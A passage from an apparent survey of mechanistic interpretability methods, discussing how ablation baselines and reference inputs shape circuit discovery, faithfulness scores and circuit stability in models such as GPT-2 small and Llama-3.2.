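Even so, they think using the mean loses little, and they answer the three objections. An off-distribution value matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant node, and even then it should hurt performance much more often than help. Unpredictable effects on the score may make results noisier and circuits larger, but are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also removed the circuit from the full network and confirmed that performance collapsed, to reduce the risk that the network needed the missing variation.

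The three-module example also shows a gap in this last check. If a search fixes M2 at zero, it may return M1 and M3 as the circuit. Removing both from the full network would hurt performance because the network needs M1, so the circuit would pass the check even though it includes M3 instead of M2.

The claim that strange values usually do harm is plausible for a single ablation chosen in advance, but a search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that happen to help. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from the Anthropic Fellows Program, gives an example using a pronoun task changed so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved this nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. In other circuits, some nodes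 tracked different information after pruning than they had in the original model.

These results count against choosing a baseline on the grounds that it gives small circuits with low loss. The same concern applies to optimal ablation, which chooses its constants to minimize loss. The results don't directly refute Gao and colleagues, though, because the replication used zero ablation, which usually gave smaller circuits. The replication's author writes in hindsight that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it would take about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name.

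Gao and colleagues have another reason to prefer the mean to patching between paired prompts. In one task, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching between them left the name in place and missed the part of the circuit that copies it. Circuits found with paired prompts got good scores more easily but were less satisfying on inspection. A mean over all the training data removes the name, so the circuit has to include the copying. This argument concerns which steps the explanation should include, as well as how accurately the baseline measures them.

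### What the optimal constant still depends on

Optimal ablation doesn't require choosing reference inputs, but a* still depends on the test inputs because it minimises an average over them. Suppose that intermediate activations would make Li and Janson's two-input classifier divide its probability between the labels. If the two inputs are equally common, the best constant makes the classifier give each label 50%, and the gap is 0.69. If one input makes up 90% of the test distribution, the best constant makes the classifier give that input's label 90%, and the gap is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about 0.33. The component's measured importance falls by about half, although the network and its response to each input are the same.

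The example also shows that a* can be a value the network never produces. The classifier is certain of its answer on either real input, so neither input gives the component an activation that leaves the classifier undecided, as a* does. The mean was criticized because it may lie where no activation ever does, and the same objection applies to a*. Li and Janson reply that almost any replacement creates an unnatural combination of activations, because the values of other neurons nearly determine each neuron's value. They consider this harmless as long as later components respond as they should.

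A defender can also reply that any explanation depends on the test distribution, and that optimal ablation at least reduces two choices of inputs to one. That is a gain, but the researcher still has to decide what counts as a constant. When ablating single components, Li and Janson allowed a different constant at each token position. For circuits they used the same constant at every position, as did *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. Li and Janson also considered a separate constant for every connection, which could lower the loss further, but worried that so many adjustable values would add to the network's computing power. The lowest possible loss therefore depends on how many separate constants the researcher allows.

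In practice, researchers approximate a*. Mueller and colleagues stop the search after at most 1,000 steps, and if it has not reached the true optimum by then, the component looks more important than it is.

If bad baselines were the main reason circuits behave differently from the full network, optimal ablation should remove most of the difference. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* tested this by checking whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. Optimal ablation brought some circuits closer to the full model on a task about completing Python documentation, but large differences remained on IOI. This may be because the IOI circuits lack components that contribute to the mistakes, which no baseline could fix.

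Training can supply a correct baseline in one case. If a network is trained with dropout, zero comes to mean that a component is switched off, and Li and Janson agree that zero ablation then measures deletion accurately. But retraining an existing network with dropout would change the network the researcher wanted to explain. It would also tend to spread each job across many components, making the network harder to interpret.

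### A correct ablation for each question

In the online discussion of Miller and colleagues' paper, one reader suggested as a compromise that each clearly stated question has its own correct ablation, which is much like the objection in the previous section. For a question about the worst case, the reader said, the most damaging possible replacement would be correct. The reader regarded mean ablation as only a way to approximate resampling with less compute.

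Miller and colleagues replied that the main point was what they had meant when they said that the ablation determines the task. But they disagreed with ranking the mean below resampling. They argued that using the mean takes no less computation than resampling, since both replace one set of values with another, and that resampling pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

The reader then explained the idea with a formula, in which f(x, y) is the output when the circuit processes the input x and everything outside it has activations y from another input. The quantity of interest is the average of f(x, y) over many draws of y. Resampling estimates this average from one draw, while mean ablation computes f(x, average of y). The average output and the output at the average are equal if f is linear in y, but neural networks are not linear. For the athletes, averaging over more draws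 would not turn the 0% from resampling into the 33% from mean ablation if every draw pushed the model towards a wrong sport. Mean ablation is therefore a different test, and can be useful when a researcher wants to remove information without suggesting another answer.

Another reader pointed out that "mean ablation" does not specify a test until someone names the dataset, and Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise. Under the compromise, a baseline can still be wrong for a given question. For example, zero is the wrong baseline for measuring how much information a component conveys. But the reply from the previous section still applies, because a clear question about a mean or a resample has to name its reference inputs.

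## The view that the explanation lies in the network's full response

On the third view, the network alone determines the answer to a question about ablation, even if the question has to specify reference inputs. Its weights determine what it would output for every input and for every value that a researcher might impose on its components. This complete map is the network's response function. An ablation score describes a small part of it, and the reference distribution only selects which part. People who hold this view, called internalists here, expect results to vary with the reference inputs, just as photographs of a building vary with where the photographer stands.

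### What the weights settle

Write R(x, a) for the output when the network runs on input x with the component under test set to the value a, and a(q) for the component's own activation on input q. The average importance from earlier then becomes:

μ(e) = average of R(x, a(x′)) − R(x, a(x)) over pairs (x, x′) drawn from D

The weights fix both R and a(q), and the distribution D affects only the averaging. The score for any D can be computed from R and the activations, but R cannot be recovered from the score for one D.

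Consider a component that has no effect on the output until its value passes 5, after which each extra unit adds 2. Its value is 4 on every test input. One researcher uses reference inputs on which the value lies between 0 and 5, finds no effect, and reports that the component is idle. Another uses reference inputs on which the value is always 8 and finds that the output rises by 6. The curve relating the component's value to the output accounts for both results and predicts others. For example, if the reference value is 8 half the time and 2 otherwise, the output will rise by 3 on average. This whole curve stays fixed when the reference inputs change, whereas in the linear example only w did.

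This is the internalist's best argument. The curve explains why the two researchers got different scores, and it would be the same if neither had run an experiment.

### Lewontin's argument from genetics

Geneticists had a similar dispute half a century ago. Some researchers used analysis of variance to estimate how much genes and environment each contribute to a trait such as IQ. The technique divides the variation around a population's average into shares for genotype, environment and the interaction between them. Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, objected that these shares describe one population in one range of environments. The causal relation itself is the norm of reaction, which gives the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment.

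One of Lewontin's diagrams shows two genotypes that both do better as the temperature rises, but at different rates, so that their lines cross. With invented heights for two varieties of a plant, it might look like this:

| Temperature | Variety 1 | Variety 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| 20°C | 25 cm | 25 cm |
| 30°C | 30 cm | 40 cm |

Both varieties average 25 cm across the three temperatures. In a cold field, variety 1 is 10 cm taller, and an analysis of variance would find a strong effect of genotype. In a hot field, variety 2 is 10 cm taller. Each variety responds to temperature in the same way whichever field is studied.

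Lewontin argues that this problem goes beyond the usual imperfection of samples. Researchers normally try to draw a representative sample, but a population's environments are a product of history, and nobody chose them to represent the norm of reaction. A larger study of the cold field would therefore give a more precise figure for that field but reveal no more of the full table. He also points out that genotype may have a small share either because the genes have little effect on the trait or because everyone in the population has the same ones. An ablation score of zero is ambiguous in the same way, because later layers may ignore the component or its value may be the same on all the inputs.

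The terms correspond roughly as follows:

| Genetics | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights |
| Environment | Input and imposed values |
| Trait | Output |
| Range of environments in a population | Test and reference distributions |
| Share of the variance | Ablation score |
| Norm of reaction | Response function |

The analogy is imperfect. An analysis of variance compares many genotypes, while an ablation study usually concerns one set of weights, so its score is more like the share of variance attributed to environment than the share attributed to genotype. Temperature also acts on a plant from outside, whereas a researcher imposes an activation inside the network. Lewontin notes that nobody can test the same human genotype in a variety of environments, but a researcher can rerun a network as often as needed. This helps the internalist, because any point of the response function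 can be checked.

Lewontin allows one exception, when the effects of genotype and environment add together. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so the population's circumstances don't matter. Networks are often not additive in this way, as the interaction for head 9.9 showed.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticises Lewontin's examples for blurring the distinction between effects and measurable factors. This hides how hard it is to move from observing that traits differ between varieties and locations to identifying the genetic and environmental factors behind the difference. A network's response function leaves a similar gap, because it gives the output for each value of a component but not what that value represents.

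### When a simple model describes a network

Internalists therefore need a way to tell when a simpler description is true of the response function. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide one. They treat both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one. An intervention overrides a rule, for instance by fixing the variable at a chosen value. The researcher assigns a separate group of neurons to each variable in the explanation, ignores the remaining neurons, and specifies how to translate each group's activations into values of its variable. The explanation is an exact abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same result:

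1. Intervene on the network, run it, and translate its state into the terms of the explanation.
2. Translate the intervention first, then apply it to the explanation and run that.

"Always" means for every intervention in a stated domain. The definition contains no average and no probabilities.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task about two pairs of shapes, where each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to carry out this algorithm, with four neurons for each pair. Given a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square, the network answers "false", because only the first pair matches. A researcher can then patch the first pair's neurons from a run that began with a square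 and a pentagon. Under the algorithm, the answer should change to "true", since neither pair now counts as matching, and the network's answer does change.

With 81 possible inputs, patching both groups of neurons, each from its own source input, allows 81³, or 531,441, experiments. Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the network and the algorithm agree throughout the domain, so nobody had to decide which inputs matter most.

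Even this domain leaves out most of the response function, because it contains only activations that some input produces. The translation is undefined for any others. Exact abstraction also either holds or fails, so Geiger and colleagues define a graded version for practical use. This version requires a measure of similarity, a statistic such as the average, and a probability distribution over interventions. A common score of this kind is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of patching experiments in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Researchers estimate it from a sample of experiments.

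The distribution of source inputs can decide the result. Suppose the shapes network had one fault, and always answered wrongly when the patched activations for the first pair came from an input whose first pair was two pentagons. If all nine possible first pairs are equally common in the source inputs, the accuracy is 89%. It rises to 100% if the source inputs include only first pairs that don't match, and falls to 67% if they include only matching ones. The exact test would reject the algorithm however rarely the fault occurred. Geiger and colleagues also mention a version that uses the largest error instead of the average. This version ignores how often each intervention occurs, but someone still has to choose which interventions to include.

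### Whether the definition of an explanation mentions data

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come close to the internalist view. They argue that a network that generalises contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations with four properties:

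- **Model-level:** they concern the network itself, not a larger product built around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to real entities instead of convenient idealisations.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they follow the causes step by step from input to output, without gaps.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show them to be wrong.

None of these properties refers to a data distribution, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of how well an explanation fits does. They call an explanation faithful over a distribution D to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer match the network's own on inputs from D. They define even the ideal explanation inside the network as an explanation of behaviour "on an input distribution".

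An internalist can accept this, because D is a test distribution and the comparison uses the network's ordinary activations, with no replacements. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criteria for establishing that an activation represents something require replacement values, which a researcher has to choose. Removing the information has to hurt the network's performance, and patching it in from another input has to make the network more likely to mistake one thing for another.

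### Reading structure from the weights

Even if the weights fix the response function, it is hard in ordinary networks to read the explanation from them without running the network. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network on the shapes task instead of building it by hand, and found that looking at its weights gave no insight into whether it used the algorithm.

A different architecture can make the weights easier to read. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, used MLP blocks that multiply two linear functions of the input together. For any chosen direction u in the block's output, this gives:

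output along u = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Here x is the block's input. The numbers λ and the directions v depend only on the weights and u, so the formula holds for every x. The directions v are perpendicular and have length 1, so shortening the formula by dropping every term with |λ| ≤ ε changes the output by at most ε times the squared length of x.

Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a puzzle from an interpretability challenge. A network labelled an image "true" if it closely resembled a secret picture of a digit or that picture's negative. Earlier researchers had worked out the rule for a conventional network but needed the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the task and recovered the secret picture from its weights alone.

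The method still needs someone to choose u. In a shallow classifier, u can be the direction for one of the labels. In deeper models, Pearce and colleagues took their directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to break activations into simpler features. These autoencoders learn from activations on a dataset, so u still depends on a choice of inputs.

Other researchers try to split a trained network's weights into parts that each carry out one mechanism. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) reasons that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the parts have to add up to the original weights. Infinitely many sets of parts meet this requirement, so the method also looks for parts of which the network needs only a few at a time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*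 (2025) defines this as using as few parts as possible on each example in the training dataset. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) also assesses which parts the network uses on each example. The parts in all these methods consist of weights, but their boundaries depend partly on a dataset.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) explains single weights in transformers where most weights are zero. An automated system writes a short description of when each weight should be active, then checks it on held-out data. This guards against descriptions that fit only a few examples, but the check still covers only the data someone supplied.

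The most direct approach is to read the weights. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model receives another network's weights as text and can neither run that network nor see its activations. Reading the weights this way uses no reference distribution, but testing the resulting explanation by experiment requires choosing inputs. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Anthropic's model Claude, also forbids running the network in most of its tests, but two experiments allow a few evaluations.

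### Guarantees over a range of replacement values

A researcher can also keep the interventions but cover a whole range of them at once, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does to find patching-robust circuits in small image networks. The researcher chooses a region Z of possible images. One copy of the network runs on an image z from Z and supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit, while a second copy runs the circuit on a test image. The circuit passes if a verification program proves that no z in Z would move the circuit's output away from the full network's by more than a set tolerance.

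The table shows how many circuits passed, depending on how the researchers had found them.

| Images | Found with zero ablation | Found with mean ablation | Found with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% |
| Runways (TaxiNet) | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% |

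The last column is 100% by design, because the search kept only circuits that passed. But these circuits were about the same size as the others, so the usual methods missed robust circuits no larger than the ones they found. The proofs are slow, however. A certified search on CIFAR-10 took about 90 minutes on average, compared with a fraction of a second for the usual methods, and the largest of the four networks had only 72 components.

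With a region instead of a distribution, the result no longer depends on how often each replacement value occurs, but it still depends on the test images, the tolerance and the boundary of Z. All the replacement values in a given test come from the same image, so the guarantee does not cover arbitrary combinations of values.

### Whether the response function is too large to explain anything

Critics object that the full response function becomes an explanation only when someone selects from it. Even with one pair of IOI prompts, a researcher could give each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads either its clean or its corrupted output, for a total of 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) possible experiments. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because they have its weights and its rules. But these facts don't help anyone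 understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the best explanation depends on which concepts people already have and what they want to use it for.

The internalist replies that selecting a fact doesn't make it true. A doctor who reports only a patient's blood pressure has chosen what to mention, but the patient's body determines the reading. A short explanation also doesn't have to favour some inputs over others. The algorithm for the shapes task fits in a sentence and covers over half a million experiments, and the formula for a bilinear block covers every possible input.

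This reply works well when a short, exact description exists, but these examples are a hand-built network and a single specially designed block. If a description is only approximate, someone has to decide which errors matter. Demanding accuracy everywhere can also make the explanation too large to be useful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* shows this with a digit classifier that has hidden layers of 13 and 11 neurons and 10 outputs. When the permitted change to each pixel of the test images increased from 0.005 to 0.05, the average certified circuit grew from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, which is most of the network. Internalists can therefore say what makes an explanation true, but for most networks they cannot get a usable one without choosing a distribution or a region.

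### Whether states that never occur belong in the explanation

Critics also object that most of the response function concerns states the network never reaches. An explanation of why a bridge carries traffic doesn't need to describe what the bridge would do at 2,000 degrees. Training adjusts a network's behaviour on the training data, so its response to a very unusual internal state may be an accident.

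One reply is to use only values that some input can produce, as Geiger and colleagues do. The weights and the set of permitted inputs determine these values, so it doesn't matter how often each input occurs. But patching two groups of neurons from different inputs can still combine values that never occur together. The permitted inputs to an image classifier also include random noise, so a researcher who wants only realistic states has to say which images are realistic.

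A bolder reply is that unvisited states belong in the explanation, because causal claims are partly about what would happen in other circumstances. Lewontin describes traits that hardly vary across the environments a species has usually lived in, but vary widely outside them. To predict the effect of a new environment, we need to know how the trait varies beyond the usual range. Similarly, an unfamiliar prompt or a change to the weights might put a network in a state it has never been in.

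This is a good reason to study unvisited states for predicting what a network will do in new conditions, but a weaker reason to include them when explaining an answer the network has already given. In the earlier example with three modules, M3 takes over only when M2 is off, so it plays no part in an ordinary answer. The internalist can point out that the response function includes this fact, since it also covers what happens when M2 is on. But in that case, the input that actually occurred determines which part of the response function explains the answer.

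## How much results change with the reference inputs

If changing the reference inputs barely affected the results, it would hardly matter in practice which of the three views is right. Some researchers have tested the size of the effect by scoring one circuit with several replacement values. Others have repeated the whole search for a circuit with different reference inputs and checked whether they found the same one. Most of these studies also varied other parts of the experiment, so some of the changes they report have other causes.

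### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their IOI circuit by replacing each ablated head's output with its mean over about seven ABC prompts per template, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full network's logit difference. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with resample ablation, which takes the output from one ABC prompt instead, and the scores were systematically lower. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated whole heads, but not when they ablated single connections.

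Wang and colleagues' mean ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.46. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues later resampled the heads outside the circuit from ABC prompts, the logit difference fell by 1.44. If the full network's average logit difference was again about 3.56, the circuit recovered only about 60% of it. The two tests also treated token positions differently, so resampling may not account for the whole gap between their results.

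Miller and colleagues also varied the number of ABC prompts in the mean, and the circuit's score rose steadily with that number. This fits the first result, because a mean over a single prompt is resample ablation. With more prompts, the mean carries less information about the names in any one of them. In a linear network, neither change would alter the average logit difference, so the differences in score come from the network's nonlinear response to the replacement values.

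All these experiments used ABC prompts, so they changed how a value was taken from the reference distribution but not the distribution itself. Some of Miller and colleagues' other changes had large effects without involving the reference inputs. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads, which leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, including those the description omits. Miller and colleagues also ran a test that ablated every connection outside the description, which matches the original hypothesis most closely. The median score was well above 100%, so the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full network did.

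The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after taking percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full network's. Taking a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. If the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the first method gives 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%. The second gives the average of 75% and 200%, or 137.5%.

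Scores for single prompts varied widely even when the method stayed the same. The middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. Scores can get this high when the full network barely prefers either name. For example, if the network's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The wide spread in the middle half is harder to explain this way. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts. The circuit also scored higher when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second.

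Miller and colleagues tested another circuit, which completes Python documentation in a four-layer model. When they ablated single connections, the circuit scored clearly higher with mean ablation than with resample ablation. The researchers who found the circuit had tested it by resampling whole heads. Miller and colleagues think those researchers might have trusted the circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had used means instead.

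### Repeating the search for a circuit

A circuit's score can change even when researchers would still include the same components, so Méloux and colleagues examined whether the choice of components is stable. They first computed exact patching scores for single connections in GPT-2 small. Across pairs of prompts, the standard deviation of a connection's score was often about half its mean.

With a standard deviation of about half the mean, averaging over 100 independent pairs would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean (0.5 ÷ √100). But exact patching is slow, so most searches in larger models estimate the scores from gradients. The standard deviation of these estimates often exceeded their mean, so the standard error after 100 pairs would be more than 10% of the mean.

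Méloux and colleagues then searched for circuits under different settings and compared them by their Jaccard index, or overlap. This is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

One of their lowest figures comes from the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. A typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. Two searches on the same data found circuits with an overlap of only 0.086, but the searches differed in two ways. One added up each connection's scores over the prompts and used mean activations as replacements. The other took the median score and used activations from corrupted prompts. A third search differed from each of these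 in only one way:

| Search | How it combined scores | Replacement value | Connections found | Overlap with search 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | Mean | 28 | 1 |
| 2 | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 |
| 3 | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 |

We can calculate how many connections the circuits share from their sizes and overlaps. An overlap of 0.571 is 16 ÷ 28, so all the connections in circuit 2 are also in circuit 1. Changing only the replacement value therefore removed 12 connections and added none. An overlap of 0.086 is 3 ÷ 35, which means circuit 3 shares three connections with circuit 1, and so at most three with circuit 2. Changing only how scores are combined, from sum to median, leaves an overlap of at most 3 ÷ 23, or 0.13, between circuits 2 and 3. Most of the drop to 0.086 comes from this change, which doesn't involve the reference inputs.

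Méloux and colleagues' results allow the same comparison between corrupted prompts and means for other models and tasks. In subject–verb agreement, the model must choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural subject.

| Model and task | Connections, corrupted prompt | Connections, mean | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
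| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0.714 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject–verb agreement | 26 | 26 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject–verb agreement | 25 | 24 | 24 | 0.960 |

These circuits are much more stable than the figure of 0.086 suggests, but a stable circuit can still match the full model poorly. On subject–verb agreement, the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about three-quarters of the prompts.

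Taking a separate mean at each token position had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tried this for Greater-Than in the Instruct model, changing only the replacement value. The search found 33 connections, of which 14 were among the 28 in circuit 1, so the overlap was 0.298.

Méloux and colleagues tested how much the circuit changes when the replacement method stays the same. They redrew the prompts at random from the same dataset 100 times and repeated the search each time. On this task and model, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of only 0.33. Changing the type of mean therefore altered the circuit about as much as redrawing the prompts did, so the figure of 0.298 is weak evidence that each type of mean picks out its own circuit.

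When Méloux and colleagues redrew the prompts, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561 across all their models and tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. On IOI, GPT-2 small came closer to that minimum (0.67) than the two Llama models (0.39 and 0.34).

When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any circuit. Most of those appeared in a minority of circuits, but a handful, including the connection from head 9.9 to the output, appeared in more than 80%.

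### Conclusions that held under a second ablation

Some conclusions are about circuits in general and don't depend on the exact membership of any one circuit. Li and Subramani drew conclusions of this kind from zero ablation, then repeated the tests with mean ablation. They studied six tasks, including addition and school science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they ranked the model's parts on 1,000 prompts and kept those that were in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They then ablated the resulting circuit on 200 new prompts and measured two things:

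- **Necessity** is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of a random set of the same size and composition, as a share of the full model's accuracy.
- **The specificity gap** is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average loss when another task's circuit is.

They concluded that circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are usually necessary but not specific, since ablating another task's circuit harms performance on the task about as much. Circuits made of individual neurons are both necessary and specific. The averages below are for their main method of ranking parts.

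| Measure | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity, heads and MLP blocks | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Necessity, neurons | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, heads and MLP blocks | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |

The individual results agreed closely too. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 for neurons. The largest disagreements came from a second ranking method, with which switching from zero to mean ablation lowered the necessity of neuron circuits from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B, and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its Instruct version.

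Li and Subramani repeated only the evaluation, on the same circuits, so their check does not show that a search with other reference inputs would find those circuits again. But a general conclusion can hold even when the circuits differ. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits from their two ranking methods had an average overlap of only 0.23, yet neuron circuits were much more specific with both methods.

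Large effects also persisted in other checks when the replacement values changed. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school maths problems by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. *Beyond Importance* (2026) divided GPT-2 small into 24 groups of components and tested how much each contributed to recalling facts. The first MLP block ranked top whether the replacement was zero, a mean or an activation from another prompt, though the sizes of the effects differed.

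Zero and mean ablation can give similar results because the mean activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports ablations of the 1% of units most involved in each of several grammatical rules. In five models, the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The mean activations in those models were tiny, so the two ablations inserted almost the same values. In GPT-2, where the means were often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. If the means in Li and Subramani's models are also near zero, the close agreement in their results is weaker evidence of robustness.

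When mean and zero ablation give different results, the choice between them can affect how groups of attention heads compare. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, found that mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study relied on zero ablation, which also removes each head's average output, and interpreted the results only as the effect of switching a group off completely. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to less common languages, found that its selected heads still mattered under zero ablation, but faithfulness scores varied more than under mean ablation.

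### How an effect depends on the rest of the network

Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain one reason why the choice of corrupted prompt matters more in some experiments than in others. They start with the interaction, the noising effect minus the denoising effect. They call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, because only the component carries information from the clean prompt. The noising effect therefore equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction in any network.

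For example, suppose the output is 3A + 2B − 2AB, where A is the component's activation and B is everything that bypasses the component. The clean prompt sets both to 1 and the corrupted prompt sets both to 0. As before, Y(p, q) is the output on prompt p when the component has its activation from prompt q:

- Y(clean, clean) = 3
- Y(clean, corrupted) = 2
- Y(corrupted, clean) = 3
- Y(corrupted, corrupted) = 0

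The pure indirect effect is 3 − 0 = 3, the noising effect is 3 − 2 = 1 and the interaction is 1 − 3 = −2. Restoring A alone recovers the full output, but removing A lowers the output by only 1 because B has much of the same effect. Head 9.9 follows this pattern, so denoising it has a much larger effect than noising it.

Now suppose the corrupted prompt is more like the clean one, so that A and B fall only to 0.5, or only to 0.9.

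| Fall in A and B | Pure indirect effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The interaction here is −2 times the change in A times the change in B. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter of its size, while the noising effect falls only by half. With very similar prompts, the interaction is therefore small compared with the effects, and noising and denoising give nearly the same result.

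Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this:

size of interaction ≤ change in the component × change in what bypasses it × maximum curvature

Curvature measures how quickly the slope of the output changes as the activations change. Noising and denoising move the component between the same two values, but the rest of the network runs on a different prompt in each case. Their effects can differ only if the slope along that move depends on the other activations, and the curvature limits how strong that dependence can be. If the output is linear in the activations, the curvature is zero and there is no interaction, however different the prompts are.

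The choice of corrupted prompt determines both changes in this bound. To see the consequences, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in each model twice, once by noising effect and once by pure indirect effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Model and task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, subject–verb agreement | One word switched between singular and plural | 0.996 |
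| GPT-2 small, IOI | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | Unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium, IOI | Unrelated names | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL, Greater-Than | End of the year changed to 01 | 0.10 |

These figures compare two directions of patching with the same prompts, so they do not directly measure the effect of changing the reference inputs. But the noising ranking also changes with the reference. With unrelated names, noising ranks head 5.5 second among GPT-2 small's 144 heads. With swapped names, head 5.5 and the circuit's other three induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before, all drop out of the top 26. The prompt still repeats a name after the swap, so patching removes little of what these heads contribute. A small interaction is therefore not a sign of a better reference, since patching with the closer prompt misses part of the circuit here.

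Interactions also explain why noising misses some of the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, and these rank between 4th and 12th by pure indirect effect but between 15th and 128th by noising. One of the main name movers, head 9.6, falls even further, from 2nd to 142nd. Noising it alone raises the logit difference by 0.473, so a researcher who relied on noising might conclude that the head harms performance.

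Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that a negative interaction does not reliably identify a backup head. When they ablated all three name movers and remeasured the other heads, three of the four backups that resemble name movers had about the same effect as before. The noising effect of head 10.2, whose interaction was small, rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting performance (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). A head's interaction score shows that its effect depends on the rest of the network, but not which part it depends on.

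Groups of heads also interact, which affects faithfulness scores. Resampling the circuit's 26 heads from ABC prompts lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but resampling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is intact, since resampling them alone lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit has been resampled, they push towards the wrong name, and resampling them too raises the logit difference by about 1.08, a reversal that scores for single heads cannot predict.

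An interaction can still be stable across replacement methods. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the pairwise interactions among the first four MLP blocks, replacing activations with either the mean over corrupted prompts or the activation from one of them. Each of the six interactions had the same sign under both methods, and no value differed by more than 0.05. Every corrupted prompt has a year ending in 01, so the mean and the single activation share the information that matters most for the task.

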